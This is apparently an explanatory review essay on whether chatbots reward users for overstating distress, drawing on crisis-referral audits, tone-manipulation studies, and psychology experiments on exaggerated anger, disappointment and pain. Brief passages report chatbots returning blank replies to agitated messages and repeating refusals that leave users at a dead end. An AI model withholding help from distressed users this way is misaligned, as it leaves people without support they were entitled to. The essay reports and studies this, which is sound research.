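Chatbots kept making referrals through 1.26 more refusals, on average, when the user had disclosed intent rather than a passive wish. Intent also multiplied the odds of a new referral after the change of subject by about ten. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean a new referral was ten times as likely. The figure of ten comes from comparing levels of severity within each chatbot, whereas the pooled percentages in the table imply odds only about three times as high. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always returned to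 the referral and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did, whatever the user had disclosed, so pooling hides how much severity mattered to the other chatbots.

How long the referrals continued depended much more on the chatbot than on severity. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 of a possible ten. A user who wanted more referrals would do better to switch chatbots than to exaggerate. The user in this test kept declining them, so disclosing intent brought more referrals that the user didn't want.

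McBain and others ran an earlier study of 30 suicide-related questions. According to Peart and colleagues, the models in that study consistently avoided answering high-risk questions directly, but their answers didn't become more cautious as the risk increased.

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, a model drafted a list of what a good reply should do, and the clinicians and counsellors edited the list and gave each item a weight. If a list had only two items, acknowledging the user's pain (weight 12) and giving the details of a crisis line (weight 18), a reply that only acknowledged the pain would score 12 out of 30, or 40%.

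Average scores hardly changed with the stage of the crisis. They were 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm, 70.0% when planning it, 71.9% when acting on it and 71.3% afterwards. Rein and colleagues conclude that models' responses don't improve as a disclosure becomes more urgent.

Models can score the same at every stage and still respond differently, because each conversation has its own list. A model that scores 70% does seven things if the list has ten equally weighted items, and fourteen if it has twenty. If clinicians asked for more in urgent cases, a flat score would mean that the models did more in those cases too. So these results show that models fell equally far short of what clinicians wanted at each stage, but they don't rule out that models did more as urgency rose.

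The scores may also seem to conflict with the near-universal referrals that Nepal and colleagues found. Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources.

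Often, though, the advice was incomplete or too general rather than missing. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. Nepal and colleagues would have counted any such suggestion as a referral, so the two audits differ mostly in their standards for adequate advice.

The *DistressBench* result closest to a test of loudness suggests that one model, Claude Fable 5, responded less often to agitated messages. It returned a blank reply in 7.5% of all conversations, 34.2% of those in the "escalation pattern" category, and 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that the blank replies were linked to agitation rather than danger. A user who got no answer to an agitated message would have good reason to try a calmer one.

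But the conversations in these categories differ in content as well as tone, so agitation may not be the trigger. Rein and colleagues also could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using the consumer app may never encounter it. The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, gave fewer blank replies.

### The same facts in a different tone

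Studies that change only a message's tone come much closer to comparing "I've been a bit low" with "everything is falling apart". The simplest method is to put an emotional sentence before an otherwise unchanged question.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested three strengths of emotional wording with questions from medical exams: slight ("I am sad"), moderate ("I am very sad") and extreme ("I am extremely sad"). They did the same for happiness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. The three models stayed close to their usual accuracy at every level. Accuracy fell slightly overall as the wording got stronger, but for some combinations of model and emotion it stayed flat or recovered at the higher levels.

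The effects were similarly small on school mathematics problems, where the emotional sentences were more colourful. A sad one raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 94.97% to 95.42% and lowered Llama 3.3's from 95.00% to 94.82%. Emotional sentences had larger effects on questions about social situations, but they helped some models and hurt others. A user couldn't learn from these effects that sounding sadder gets better answers.

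Accuracy fell more when the researchers paraphrased the mathematics problem itself to convey surprise, dropping by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points across four models. Distressed people may leave out facts or put them in a confusing order, which could make the answers worse. Tests that put one emotional sentence in front of a neutral question don't capture this, because distressed people don't usually write that way.

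In a second study of emotional intensity, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of anger, joy, insecurity and encouragement to questions for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy changed by about 2% at most, and hardly at all with expressions of insecurity. They rated each expression's intensity from 1 to 10 but reported averages for each emotion, not for each intensity level. Their results therefore support the finding that emotional wording has little effect on accuracy, but not the finding that extreme wording has little more effect than slight wording.

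Patel and colleagues also measured how positive the model's feedback was, which is closer to warmth. They asked it for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, with and without an emotional addition, and then had it judge which feedback was more positive. If the addition made no difference, each version would win half the time. The emotional version won only 22% to 27% of the comparisons when the model wrote the expressions of insecurity, and 37% to 43% when people wrote them. Sounding insecure therefore brought less positive feedback, whereas the claim requires it to bring more.

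This is weak evidence because GPT-4o mini wrote most of the expressions, answered them and judged its own answers, and the study has no significance tests. Giving positive feedback on a poem is also different from being kind to the person who wrote it.

Medical advice is a better test, because a chatbot can recommend more or less care. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took patients' questions from a Reddit forum and a set of simulated cancer cases, and altered them without changing the clinical facts. One version used dramatic, "colorful" language, another sounded uncertain, and others added exclamation marks or put everything in capitals or lower case. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old, answered each version. The researchers checked whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician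 or receiving some clinical resource.

Models answer the same question a little differently every time, so the researchers also sent the original questions again and subtracted the resulting changes. The table gives the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
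|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic wording led the models to send more patients home than any other change did, and clinicians' answers suggest that many of those patients needed more care. Exclamation marks and capitals had a similar but smaller effect.

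Even so, the table doesn't show that dramatic wording led to less care overall. The third column counts only changes towards managing at home. If it and the second column are both shares of all cases, as their definitions suggest, then dramatic wording also moved about 6.4% of cases the other way, almost as many as the 6.5% it moved towards managing at home. For clinical resources, the same subtraction implies that most changes were towards more care, since advice changed in 6.9% of cases but towards less care in only 1.1%. Lower case is one of the quietest ways to type, yet nearly all of its effect on the advice about managing at home was towards less care.

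Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as brittleness, meaning that the advice is easily disturbed, and warn against expecting any particular change to a message to shift the advice in a consistent direction. That seems right, and it means a patient who tried dramatic language with these models could not have counted on it to change the advice in the way they wanted.

Dramatic language also differs somewhat from distress. The dramatic versions of the messages, written by a small Llama model, scored as slightly less negative than the originals on an automatic measure of sentiment, so these patients may have come across as theatrical rather than desperate.

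### Which response rules fit

The crisis audits and the tone studies mostly tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The crisis audits mostly changed what people disclosed or when they disclosed it, and found that models respond to the disclosure. The tone studies kept the content of ordinary questions fixed, and found that the strength of the emotion barely affects whether models answer correctly. The crisis audits also used mostly newer models. Both sets of results could be true of a chatbot whose responses depend heavily on the facts in a message and very little on how intensely the user expresses them.

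| What changed | What the researchers measured | Response rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the same cues (Peart and colleagues) | Strength of the safeguarding response | Stronger when the cues come together, possibly because of a threshold for each message |
| Severity (Nepal and colleagues) | Referral in the first reply | A threshold at or below a passive wish to be dead |
| Severity (Nepal and colleagues) | Referrals after a refusal or a change of subject | A graded increase, which varies greatly between chatbots |
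| Stage of the crisis (Rein and colleagues) | Share of the clinicians' list met | Flat or graded, depending on how much the lists ask for |
| Strength of emotion (Zhao and colleagues) | Correct answers to exam questions | Flat or nearly flat |
| Dramatic wording (Gourabathina and colleagues) | Medical advice | No stable rule |

None of these rules clearly rewards more intense language by itself. The graded increase in referrals comes closest, but a user would trigger it by claiming a more dangerous intention, not by describing the same one more desperately.

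The table also leaves out much of what a lonely or unhappy person might want from a chatbot. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.7 Flash urged the user to seek outside help in 99.9% of its replies after a refusal, but it offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% and asked about the user's safety in 2.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 urged outside help in 2.6% of its replies, but it offered to continue and asked about safety in all of them. Among the 17 chatbots, those that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

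More referrals can therefore come with less attention. If the same were true within a single chatbot, users who claimed to be in more danger might get more phone numbers and less conversation. This is a guess, because Nepal and colleagues report these behaviours for each chatbot rather than for each level of severity.

Chatbots may already be so warm in a crisis that expressing more distress can't make them much warmer. The median model in the audit by Rein and colleagues met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion, but only 46.0% of those for steps that would calm the user down. Someone who has already disclosed suicidal thoughts will usually get a kind reply without sounding more desperate. Expressing more distress could increase warmth much more in conversations about ordinary unhappiness.

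Accuracy is an even poorer measure of warmth, because the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is the same whether the person asking is calm or in tears. A chatbot could answer both people correctly and refer neither to a hotline, yet write a much longer reply to one of them.

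## Experiments on whether people overstate feelings when it pays

Users might not start to exaggerate even if a chatbot gave warmer replies to more intense messages. Psychologists have tested whether people report stronger feelings when doing so can bring a reward. These experiments did not involve chatbots, and most studied anger, disappointment or physical pain. Some gave participants an obvious reason to exaggerate, while others simply rewarded stronger reports, which is closer to how a chatbot user might pick up the habit.

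### Anger in a bargaining game

Andrade and Ho (2009), in *Gaming emotions in social interactions*, compared the anger people reported in private with the anger they reported when it could earn them money. They put people into anonymous pairs in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave one member of each pair, the proposer, $10 to divide. The other, the receiver, had to accept any offer. Every proposer kept the larger share. The receivers then rated their anger from 0 to 100, and on average they reported only mild anger.

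In the next game, the same proposers divided the money, but now a receiver could refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. All the receivers first rated their anger a second time, and half of them knew that the proposer would see the rating before making an offer. According to Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry*, those receivers significantly inflated their anger, and angrier receivers got a larger share. One participant admitted, "I did it on purpose in order to be treated more fairly." Neither the earlier unfair split nor the repeated rating explains the difference, because the other half had experienced both.

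Reporting anger probably helped receivers because proposers feared that an angry receiver would reject a poor offer out of spite. When Andrade and Ho let receivers report either their anger or how far the offer had fallen short of their expectations, most chose anger.

The benefit depended on whether proposers trusted the ratings. In a further experiment, proposers who found the ratings credible offered more to angrier receivers. Those who noticed that a receiver could be pretending ignored the ratings completely, so a receiver who really was furious gained no more from them than one who was pretending. The listener in Kartik's model would have allowed for some exaggeration and still learned something from each rating. Ignoring the ratings is closer to what cheap-talk models call babbling, where the listener learns nothing from the message, and it makes sense when receivers can give a higher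 rating without penalty.

Anger worked in the experiment because the other person feared losing money, but a chatbot has no money to lose if a user leaves. Users could still be tempted to exaggerate if they expect a better reply. Ho also warns that faking an emotion repeatedly may not work as well as it did in this single, anonymous encounter. Chatbot users come back often, but if the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, each new one is like a first encounter.

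### Disappointment is safer than anger

How much people exaggerate also depends on which feelings they can report. Van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues (2018), in *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining*, ran three experiments with 225 students at Leiden University. Another player offered each student 20 out of 100 chips. The students privately rated their anger and disappointment from 0 to 100. They learned only afterward that they could send ratings to the other player, who would read them before making a final offer.

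| What students could send | Anger felt | Anger sent | Disappointment felt | Disappointment sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger only | 43.5 | 64.2 | – | – |
| Disappointment only | – | – | 55.5 | 72.3 |
| Both, first experiment | 39.7 | 37.6 | 59.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, second experiment | 38.1 | 44.1 | 58.5 | 72.9 |
| Both, weak bargaining position | 45.1 | 39.1 | 56.2 | 69.3 |
| Both, strong bargaining position | 51.9 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 68.4 |

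Students who could send only anger exaggerated it by about 21 points. When students could send both anger and disappointment, they exaggerated their disappointment by 9 to 14 points, and their average anger didn't change significantly in the first two experiments. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that anger is risky because it can provoke the other player, while disappointment shows that the offer is too low without sounding hostile and may make the other player feel guilty.

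The third experiment tested this by varying how much each player would lose if the student refused. In the weak position, the student would lose 90% of their chips and the other player only 10%. In the strong position, these percentages were reversed. Both groups felt about equally angry, but the anger they sent averaged 39.1 in the weak group and 56.6 in the strong group. Disappointment rose in both groups.

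Students misreported in both directions, so much of the misreporting doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 19 students sent a higher anger rating than they had reported in private, 19 sent a lower one and one sent the same. The two ratings differed by an average of 13 points, ignoring direction, although some of that must be imprecision, since it's hard to click on the same point of a line twice. A study of chatbot users that looked only at average intensity could miss misreporting too, because users who overstate their distress could cancel out users who play it down.

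Distress seems more like disappointment than like anger, because people express both to get help rather than to threaten. If so, the increases of 9 to 17 points for disappointment are a better guide to chatbot users than the 21 points for anger. They are also less certain, because every student's second rating went to the other player and no group rated its feelings twice in private. Disappointment rose in every condition, and part of that rise may have come from thinking about the offer for longer. The lack of a private comparison group hardly matters for anger, because the large increase appeared only when students had no other feeling to send.

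These students exaggerated before anyone had rewarded them for it. In the first experiment, they all learned afterwards that the other player had refused to change the offer. People may bring a habit of exaggerating, learned from parents, teachers or customer service, to their first conversation with a chatbot. A researcher who found exaggerated messages would still need to show that the chatbot had strengthened the habit.

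### Angry customers and the people who compensate them

In customer service, as in a chatbot conversation, one side asks for help and the other decides how much to give. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues ran four studies of how service employees compensate customers who express mild or intense anger. The results depended on the employees' "power distance", which is how far they accept differences in power and status as legitimate. Employees low in power distance gave more to intensely angry customers than to mildly angry ones, because they felt threatened. Those high in power distance gave intensely angry customers less, because they found such anger inappropriate.

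When the researchers reduced the sense of threat, employees low in power distance also gave more to the mildly angry customers. Glikson and colleagues cite negotiation research by Adam and Brett (2018), in which people conceded more to mild or moderate anger than to intense anger or none at all. People who respond this way reward some exaggeration of anger but punish too much.

A chatbot can't fear for its job or its safety, so the results without a threat are probably more relevant. But chatbots learn from human writing and judgements, so they could reproduce either pattern. The research also measures how employees respond, not whether customers exaggerate. There is some reason to think customers might, since Glikson and colleagues cite a study in which some customers believed that aggressive behaviour brings more generous compensation. Customers could easily believe the same about a company's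 chatbot, whether or not it's true.

### Rewarding people for reporting more pain

Pain researchers have tested whether rewards can change what people report even when, unlike the participant who exaggerated "on purpose", they don't plan to exaggerate. In *Pain rewarded*, Adamczyk, Luedtke and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to Fordyce, who suggested in the 1970s that attention or money can help keep pain going. A patient who gets sympathy for hurting may keep hurting, or keep acting as if in pain, after the injury has healed. Adamczyk and colleagues count an experiment by Jolliffe and Nicholas (2004), which used verbal rewards for pain reports, among the more effective attempts to produce this effect in healthy people, and a 1996 experiment by Lousberg and others among the less effective.

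Lousberg tried again with a larger design in *Pain report and pain-related evoked potentials operantly conditioned* (Lousberg, Vuurman and colleagues, 2005). Healthy volunteers received 45 painful stimuli of the same physical strength and rated each one. One group got a reward whenever a rating was higher than the one before, and another whenever it was lower. A third group got random feedback, and a fourth got none. The group rewarded for higher ratings gave the highest ratings, the group rewarded for lower ratings gave the lowest, and the other two came in between. The results held after the researchers controlled for how much each volunteer wanted to make a good impression.

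In the group rewarded for higher ratings, volunteers earned a reward only when a rating exceeded their previous one, so repeating a high rating would have earned nothing more. A chatbot that responds to the intensity of each message would keep rewarding the same strong words, so its users would have less reason to keep escalating once they had found wording that worked.

Adamczyk, Buglewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Reward for Pain*, looked for every experiment of this kind on healthy people. They found eight, with 401 participants, but could combine the results of only five, which had just 110 participants. Conditioning raised reported pain by 0.80 standard deviations when the stimulus did not get stronger. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the conditioned group reported more pain than about 79% of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.27 to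 1.33, or from 61% to 91%. People also kept reporting pain after the stimulus had dropped below their pain threshold, but that estimate was even less certain (interval 0.08 to 2.46).

Adamczyk and colleagues warn that participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Participants who notice that higher pain ratings bring rewards can deliberately exaggerate, as people did in the bargaining games. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that rewards change reports of pain, but much weaker evidence that they do so without people being aware of it.

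Experiments with feedback on a screen add to this doubt. In *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning*, the feedback on pain ratings was a single word, "Good!" or "Bad!", and it had no significant effect. An earlier study had succeeded with "Too high!" and "Too low!", which showed participants how to change their ratings. Both studies tried to lower reported pain. They also differed in ways other than wording, so the wording may not explain the different results. Still, the comparison suggests that feedback works better when it makes clear what people should do. A sympathetic reply from a chatbot is much longer than one word, but it doesn't indicate that the user should sound more distressed next time.

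Feedback can also change what people believe about their own feelings. In *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation*, participants had learned to feel extra pain after a dummy treatment. The researchers said they would compare each pain rating with the participant's physiological response, and a screen then showed messages such as "Wrong! Too high". This reduced the extra pain. Participants who trusted the feedback could have lowered their ratings sincerely. A chatbot that answers "this sounds really serious" might have the opposite effect on someone who trusts it, though this is speculation.

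### Whether the feeling changes along with the report

If a reward makes people feel more pain, their higher reports aren't overstatements. Lousberg and colleagues found some evidence of this when they recorded the brain's electrical response to each stimulus, which also shifted with the conditioning. This suggests that the rewards affected more than people's reports, although such responses can also grow when people pay closer attention to a stimulus.

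Flury, Löffler and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional-Motivational and Sensory-Discriminative Pain Responses*, found that behaviour could change while reported feelings stayed the same. They analysed data from 58 healthy adults, who could avoid a burst of heat on the hand by pressing a key before a blue circle disappeared. In the second half of the task, some earned money for each success, while others got money regardless of how they did. Those paid for success became faster and avoided the heat more often, but they didn't rate heat as more intense or unpleasant afterwards. The reward was for avoiding pain rather than reporting it, which may be why the result differs from that of Lousberg and colleagues.

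A partner's attention is more like what a chatbot offers than money is. *When shared pain is not half the pain* (2021) reports that people with chronic pain described more pain and had stronger nervous system responses when with a spouse who habitually rewarded expressions of pain. But the spouses weren't randomly assigned, so some may have become attentive because their partners were already unusually sensitive to pain.

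Researchers can see when a pain rating rises without cause, because they control the stimulus. They can't hold a user's sadness constant, so overstatement is harder to detect in messages about distress. The participants were also mostly healthy people in a laboratory with little at stake, whereas a lonely person may value a caring reply much more than a volunteer values the word "Good!".

### When milder behaviour stops working

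The user who got little response to "I've been a bit low" tried something stronger. Behaviour analysts, who study how consequences shape what people do, have seen a similar sequence in people with problem behaviour. A person may have several behaviours that bring the same result, such as attention, and may start with the mildest and turn to the severe ones only when the mildest one doesn't work.

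Harding, Wacker and colleagues, in *Analysis of response class hierarchies with attention-maintained problem behaviors*, applied extinction separately to different problem behaviours in two participants. The mild and severe behaviours seemed to serve the same purpose, and the mild ones nearly always came first. *Extinction Effects During Assessment and Treatment of Behavior Disorders in Applied Settings* (1998) describes two boys at elementary school whose teachers had reported several problem behaviours, but who each showed only one of them during the assessment. That would make sense if the first behaviour got the boys what they wanted, so they didn't need the others.

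These cases are the closest match to the escalation in the chatbot example, but there are only four, and they concern actions rather than descriptions of feelings. A child who starts hitting when nobody responds to whining may be just as upset as the hitting suggests, so the hitting isn't necessarily an overstatement. An adult using a chatbot also has many more choices, including explaining the problem more clearly or ringing someone.

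People also often don't escalate a behaviour when it stops working. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) examined 113 sets of data and found an initial increase in the behaviour in only 24% of them. The increase was in how often people did something, so the equivalent for a chatbot user might be sending the same complaint three times rather than making it sound worse. Such increases seem more common when the only treatment is extinction, which means no longer rewarding the behaviour. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, cite a rate of 43% for self-injury treated with extinction alone, and less than half that when therapists combined extinction with other procedures.

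### Whether dismissal makes people feel worse

The stronger second message could also be accurate if the first reply made the user feel worse. Experiments that compare invalidation with validation (telling people that their feelings make sense) test part of this explanation.

In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) asked 126 undergraduates in Toronto to listen to two upsetting stories and imagine themselves in each. In one, their mother rejected them over poor exam marks, and in the other they made terrible mistakes in a job interview. After each story they rated 12 emotions, and a computer picked out the strongest. After one story the students were told on the computer that 90% of others had reported similar feelings, and after the other that only 10% had. Throughout, they turned a dial to show how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

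Mood clearly improved after the invalidating message, from 4.34 to 5.46. After the validating message, it rose only from 4.07 to 4.21, which could be chance. Relief that the story was over can't easily explain the difference, because both stories had ended by then. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the students may have been surprised or interested. Some may have found it reassuring that hardly anyone else felt so bad. Linehan's theory implies that people who struggle to manage their emotions should react more strongly to invalidation, but the students showed no such pattern.

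Earlier experiments, which Kuo and colleagues summarise, mostly found that invalidation does make people feel worse. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave students stressful mathematics problems, and those who received invalidating feedback reported more negative feelings and had faster heart rates. Heart rate is useful evidence here because a pulse is much harder to exaggerate than a rating. Greville-Harris and others (2016) also found higher heart rates after invalidating feedback than after validating or neutral feedback, with no significant difference between the latter two.

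The length of the treatment may explain the conflict. In the earlier experiments, people received feedback repeatedly during difficult tasks that could last half an hour. In Toronto, participants saw a two-sentence message from a computer for ten seconds. The message described their feeling as unusual, which is a mild form of dismissal.

These results make it plausible that a series of dismissive replies from a chatbot would make a user feel worse, so that stronger messages would be sincere. They give less reason to expect this from a single bland reply with some tips about sleep, which is arguably closer to the neutral feedback that did no measurable harm compared with validation. The experiments also measured how people felt, not how they would have described their feelings to whoever had dismissed them, so they can't show how much of a stronger second message would be new distress and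 how much would be exaggeration.

### Giving the reward whatever people do

To reduce a problem behaviour, therapists can break its connection with the reward, for example by giving the reward on a timer, whatever the person does. If a child screams for attention, an adult might talk to the child every minute, whether or not the child has screamed. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) review this method in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* and describe it as a routine way to reduce undesirable behaviour. They suggest that it may work partly because the attention prompts the person to do something else.

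One worry is that the reward will sometimes follow the problem behaviour by accident and strengthen it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons developed odd rituals, such as turning in circles, when food arrived at fixed times whatever they did. He thought each bird was repeating what it happened to be doing when the food came. Later researchers watched more carefully and found that the birds mostly behaved alike, in ways that resembled how pigeons search for food. When birds that had learned to peck a key for food began to get it whether or not they pecked, they pecked less, and in many cases almost stopped.

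People, presumably unlike pigeons, can form beliefs about coincidences. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which participants tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. The word appeared on a fixed schedule that they couldn't influence, but those who saw it only every six minutes reported more control than the other groups did. In another experiment, by Ono, only three of 20 students developed consistent superstitious behaviour with a set of levers. So a few chatbot users might come to believe that strong words get better replies even if the chatbot responds equally well to mild ones, but most probably wouldn't act on that belief for long.

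A chatbot answers only when someone writes, so it can't offer care on a fixed schedule. It can come closest by answering mild and intense descriptions of the same problem with equal care, while still responding differently when a user discloses something more dangerous.

### Teaching a milder request that works

In another treatment, functional communication training, the therapist finds out what a destructive behaviour achieves, such as attention or a break from a task, and teaches the person to get the same thing with a simple request, such as handing over a card. The request works every time at first, while the destructive behaviour no longer gets the person what they want.

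Briggs and colleagues examined the records of 25 such treatments, which had reduced destructive behaviour by an average of 92%. The 20 patients were between 2 and 19 years old, with an average age of 7.5, and most had an intellectual disability. Only four of the 25 treatments were for behaviour maintained by attention alone. We can't use the 92% average to predict how an adult who wants a kinder reply would behave. Such adults would need less training, though, because they already know how to write a calm message and only have to learn that it works.

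The treatment also relied on extinction, which developers can't safely copy because a chatbot that ignored intense messages could abandon someone in danger. Extinction is controversial even in the clinic. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* describes objections from autism rights and neurodiversity activists, one of whom argues that it can cause trauma. Yet treatments often depend on it. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction* acknowledges that rewarding better behaviour is sometimes enough by itself, but warns that if therapists always avoid extinction, people who need it could miss out on effective treatment.

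*Kind Extinction* describes a compromise for when a child has a tantrum over tidying up. The therapist might immediately offer a hand to hold and say, "I can see you're frustrated," but gives the child a break and a toy only when the child asks for them in the way the therapist has taught. This works as a compromise because the child wants the break more than the comfort. But for many chatbot users the comfort is the reward, so a chatbot that comforted people only after intense messages would strengthen the behaviour it was supposed to reduce.

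A milder request also has to keep working. Once the training had succeeded, the therapists made the reward less available, as a busy parent would have to. The destructive behaviour came back at least once in 19 of the 25 treatments, and after 47 of the 111 reductions (42%). These counts probably overstate the problem, because Briggs and colleagues counted a return whenever the highest rate in the three sessions after a reduction exceeded the highest in the five sessions before it. If the rates only fluctuated at random, and no two were equal, the highest of the eight would fall in the last three 37.5% of the time. Sessions with no destructive behaviour would make such a chance result less likely.

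When the behaviour did return, the increases were large. Its highest rate rose on average from 13% of the level before treatment to 66%, and in some cases it went above the original level. Similarly, if an update made a chatbot's replies to plain messages shorter or cooler, users who had stopped exaggerating because calm wording worked might return to their earlier, stronger wording.

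## How people adjust what they tell chatbots and other algorithms

People exaggerate their feelings to influence one another, but they may treat software differently because it can't take offence or feel guilty, and because most users have only a vague idea of what it responds to. The closest evidence comes from people who rated songs for a recommender, applied for places that an AI would award, or talked to chatbots about their mental health. Some expressed stronger reactions than they had, and others withheld information.

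### Turning up the signals that count

Streaming services choose songs partly based on what each listener has played, skipped and liked. Listeners who know this can press "like" to influence what comes next rather than to record what they enjoy. To test whether they do, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song, and a third got no such information.

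The group that had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and the group that had read about listening time rated 6.4. Every group heard randomly chosen songs, so different recommendations can't explain the gap. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet that group gave about three fewer ratings than the group with no information, so participants weren't just following hints in the instructions.

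In a study by Cen and colleagues, half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the researchers were studying the public's taste. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. But they didn't follow the information about the algorithm any more closely than the others. The researchers suggest that these participants relied on an existing belief that ratings matter most. Chatbot users may likewise start out believing that strong words work, whatever their chatbot does.

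Giving more ratings doesn't necessarily mean giving less honest ones, but some participants described misleading the algorithm. One "hated" a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others held back likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. About 47% described adjusting their behaviour for an algorithm in ordinary life, 28% didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate runs and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

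The punk fan overstated a preference to help the algorithm, which had no button for "more like this, but not this one". A chatbot user can write "please just listen" or "I'd like a longer answer". Exaggeration therefore seems most likely among people who don't think to ask, or who would feel silly asking for sympathy. They would also have to work out what the chatbot responds to themselves, whereas the participants in the experiment read it on the screen.

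### Guessing what an AI values

People who don't know what an algorithm responds to have to guess, and they may guess that it gives no weight to feelings. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs and college places. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them claimed to be more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person to.

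Another study included people who expected no assessment, which gives some idea of how people describe themselves when they have nothing to gain. Their average score for analytical thinking was 5.42, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both, but more than twice as much for the AI.

The cause seems to be a belief that AI values logic over feeling, because the effect changed when researchers challenged that belief. Participants asked to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition emphasized analytical qualities less in their self-descriptions than people facing an ordinary AI assessment, and slightly less than people facing a human.

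Something similar could happen with a chatbot. New users who think of it as a calculating machine may describe their troubles with little emotion, then show more feeling after a few warm replies change how they see it. Their messages would become more intense over the weeks, which could look like growing exaggeration even if they were only starting to express what they had felt all along.

These studies are good evidence that people adapt to what they think an AI values, but they don't show whether chatbot users would adapt by sounding more or less distressed. People looking for comfort may not want to seem capable, as job applicants do, and an intuitive approach to a task differs from distress.

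### Whether the tone spreads to other people

A habit of using strong language with a chatbot would matter more if people carried it into other conversations. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to work with GPT-4o on a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints, and then on an ethical dilemma. When asking for improvements, participants had to praise the model, blame it, express anger or stay neutral. They then had five minutes to answer an email from a subordinate who had forgotten a required test before a product release.

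Participants had to write this email without AI. To catch anyone who used it, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious", and they excluded the 19 replies that contained the word.

People who had blamed the model wrote emails with more negative emotion than people who had praised it (average ratings of 2.21 and 1.38). Their emails also came across as more hostile and more disappointed. Bernays and colleagues report these differences between blame and praise, not between either and the neutral tone, so blaming the model may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. Participants wrote the email soon after the chat, so the result could reflect either a passing mood or a habit. The researchers chose each participant's tone and didn't require anyone to sound distressed.

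On a five-point scale, raters in the experiment also judged that GPT-4o improved its statement more after praise (3.70) or anger (3.53) than after neutral requests (2.84). Ratings after blame (3.32) did not differ significantly from those after neutral requests. Users who noticed this pattern might learn to be encouraging rather than desperate.

### After an unsatisfactory answer

The user who got a thin reply to "I've been a bit low" tried again with stronger words, but others may react differently. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation reaches a dead end where the user "escalates or stops interacting". The claim that chatbots teach overstatement depends on how many users do each, and on what escalating involves, since a user might swear at the chatbot rather than describe the problem more desperately. *Even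 GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, relays a complaint about having to "fight with AI to get empathy". This sounds closer to overstatement, though people can also fight by arguing or explaining.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked about refusals in more detail, surveying 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and then interviewing six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because a blunt refusal made it clear that "something you said is tripping the system". She was starting to work out the rule behind the chatbot's responses, but she learned only which words to avoid.

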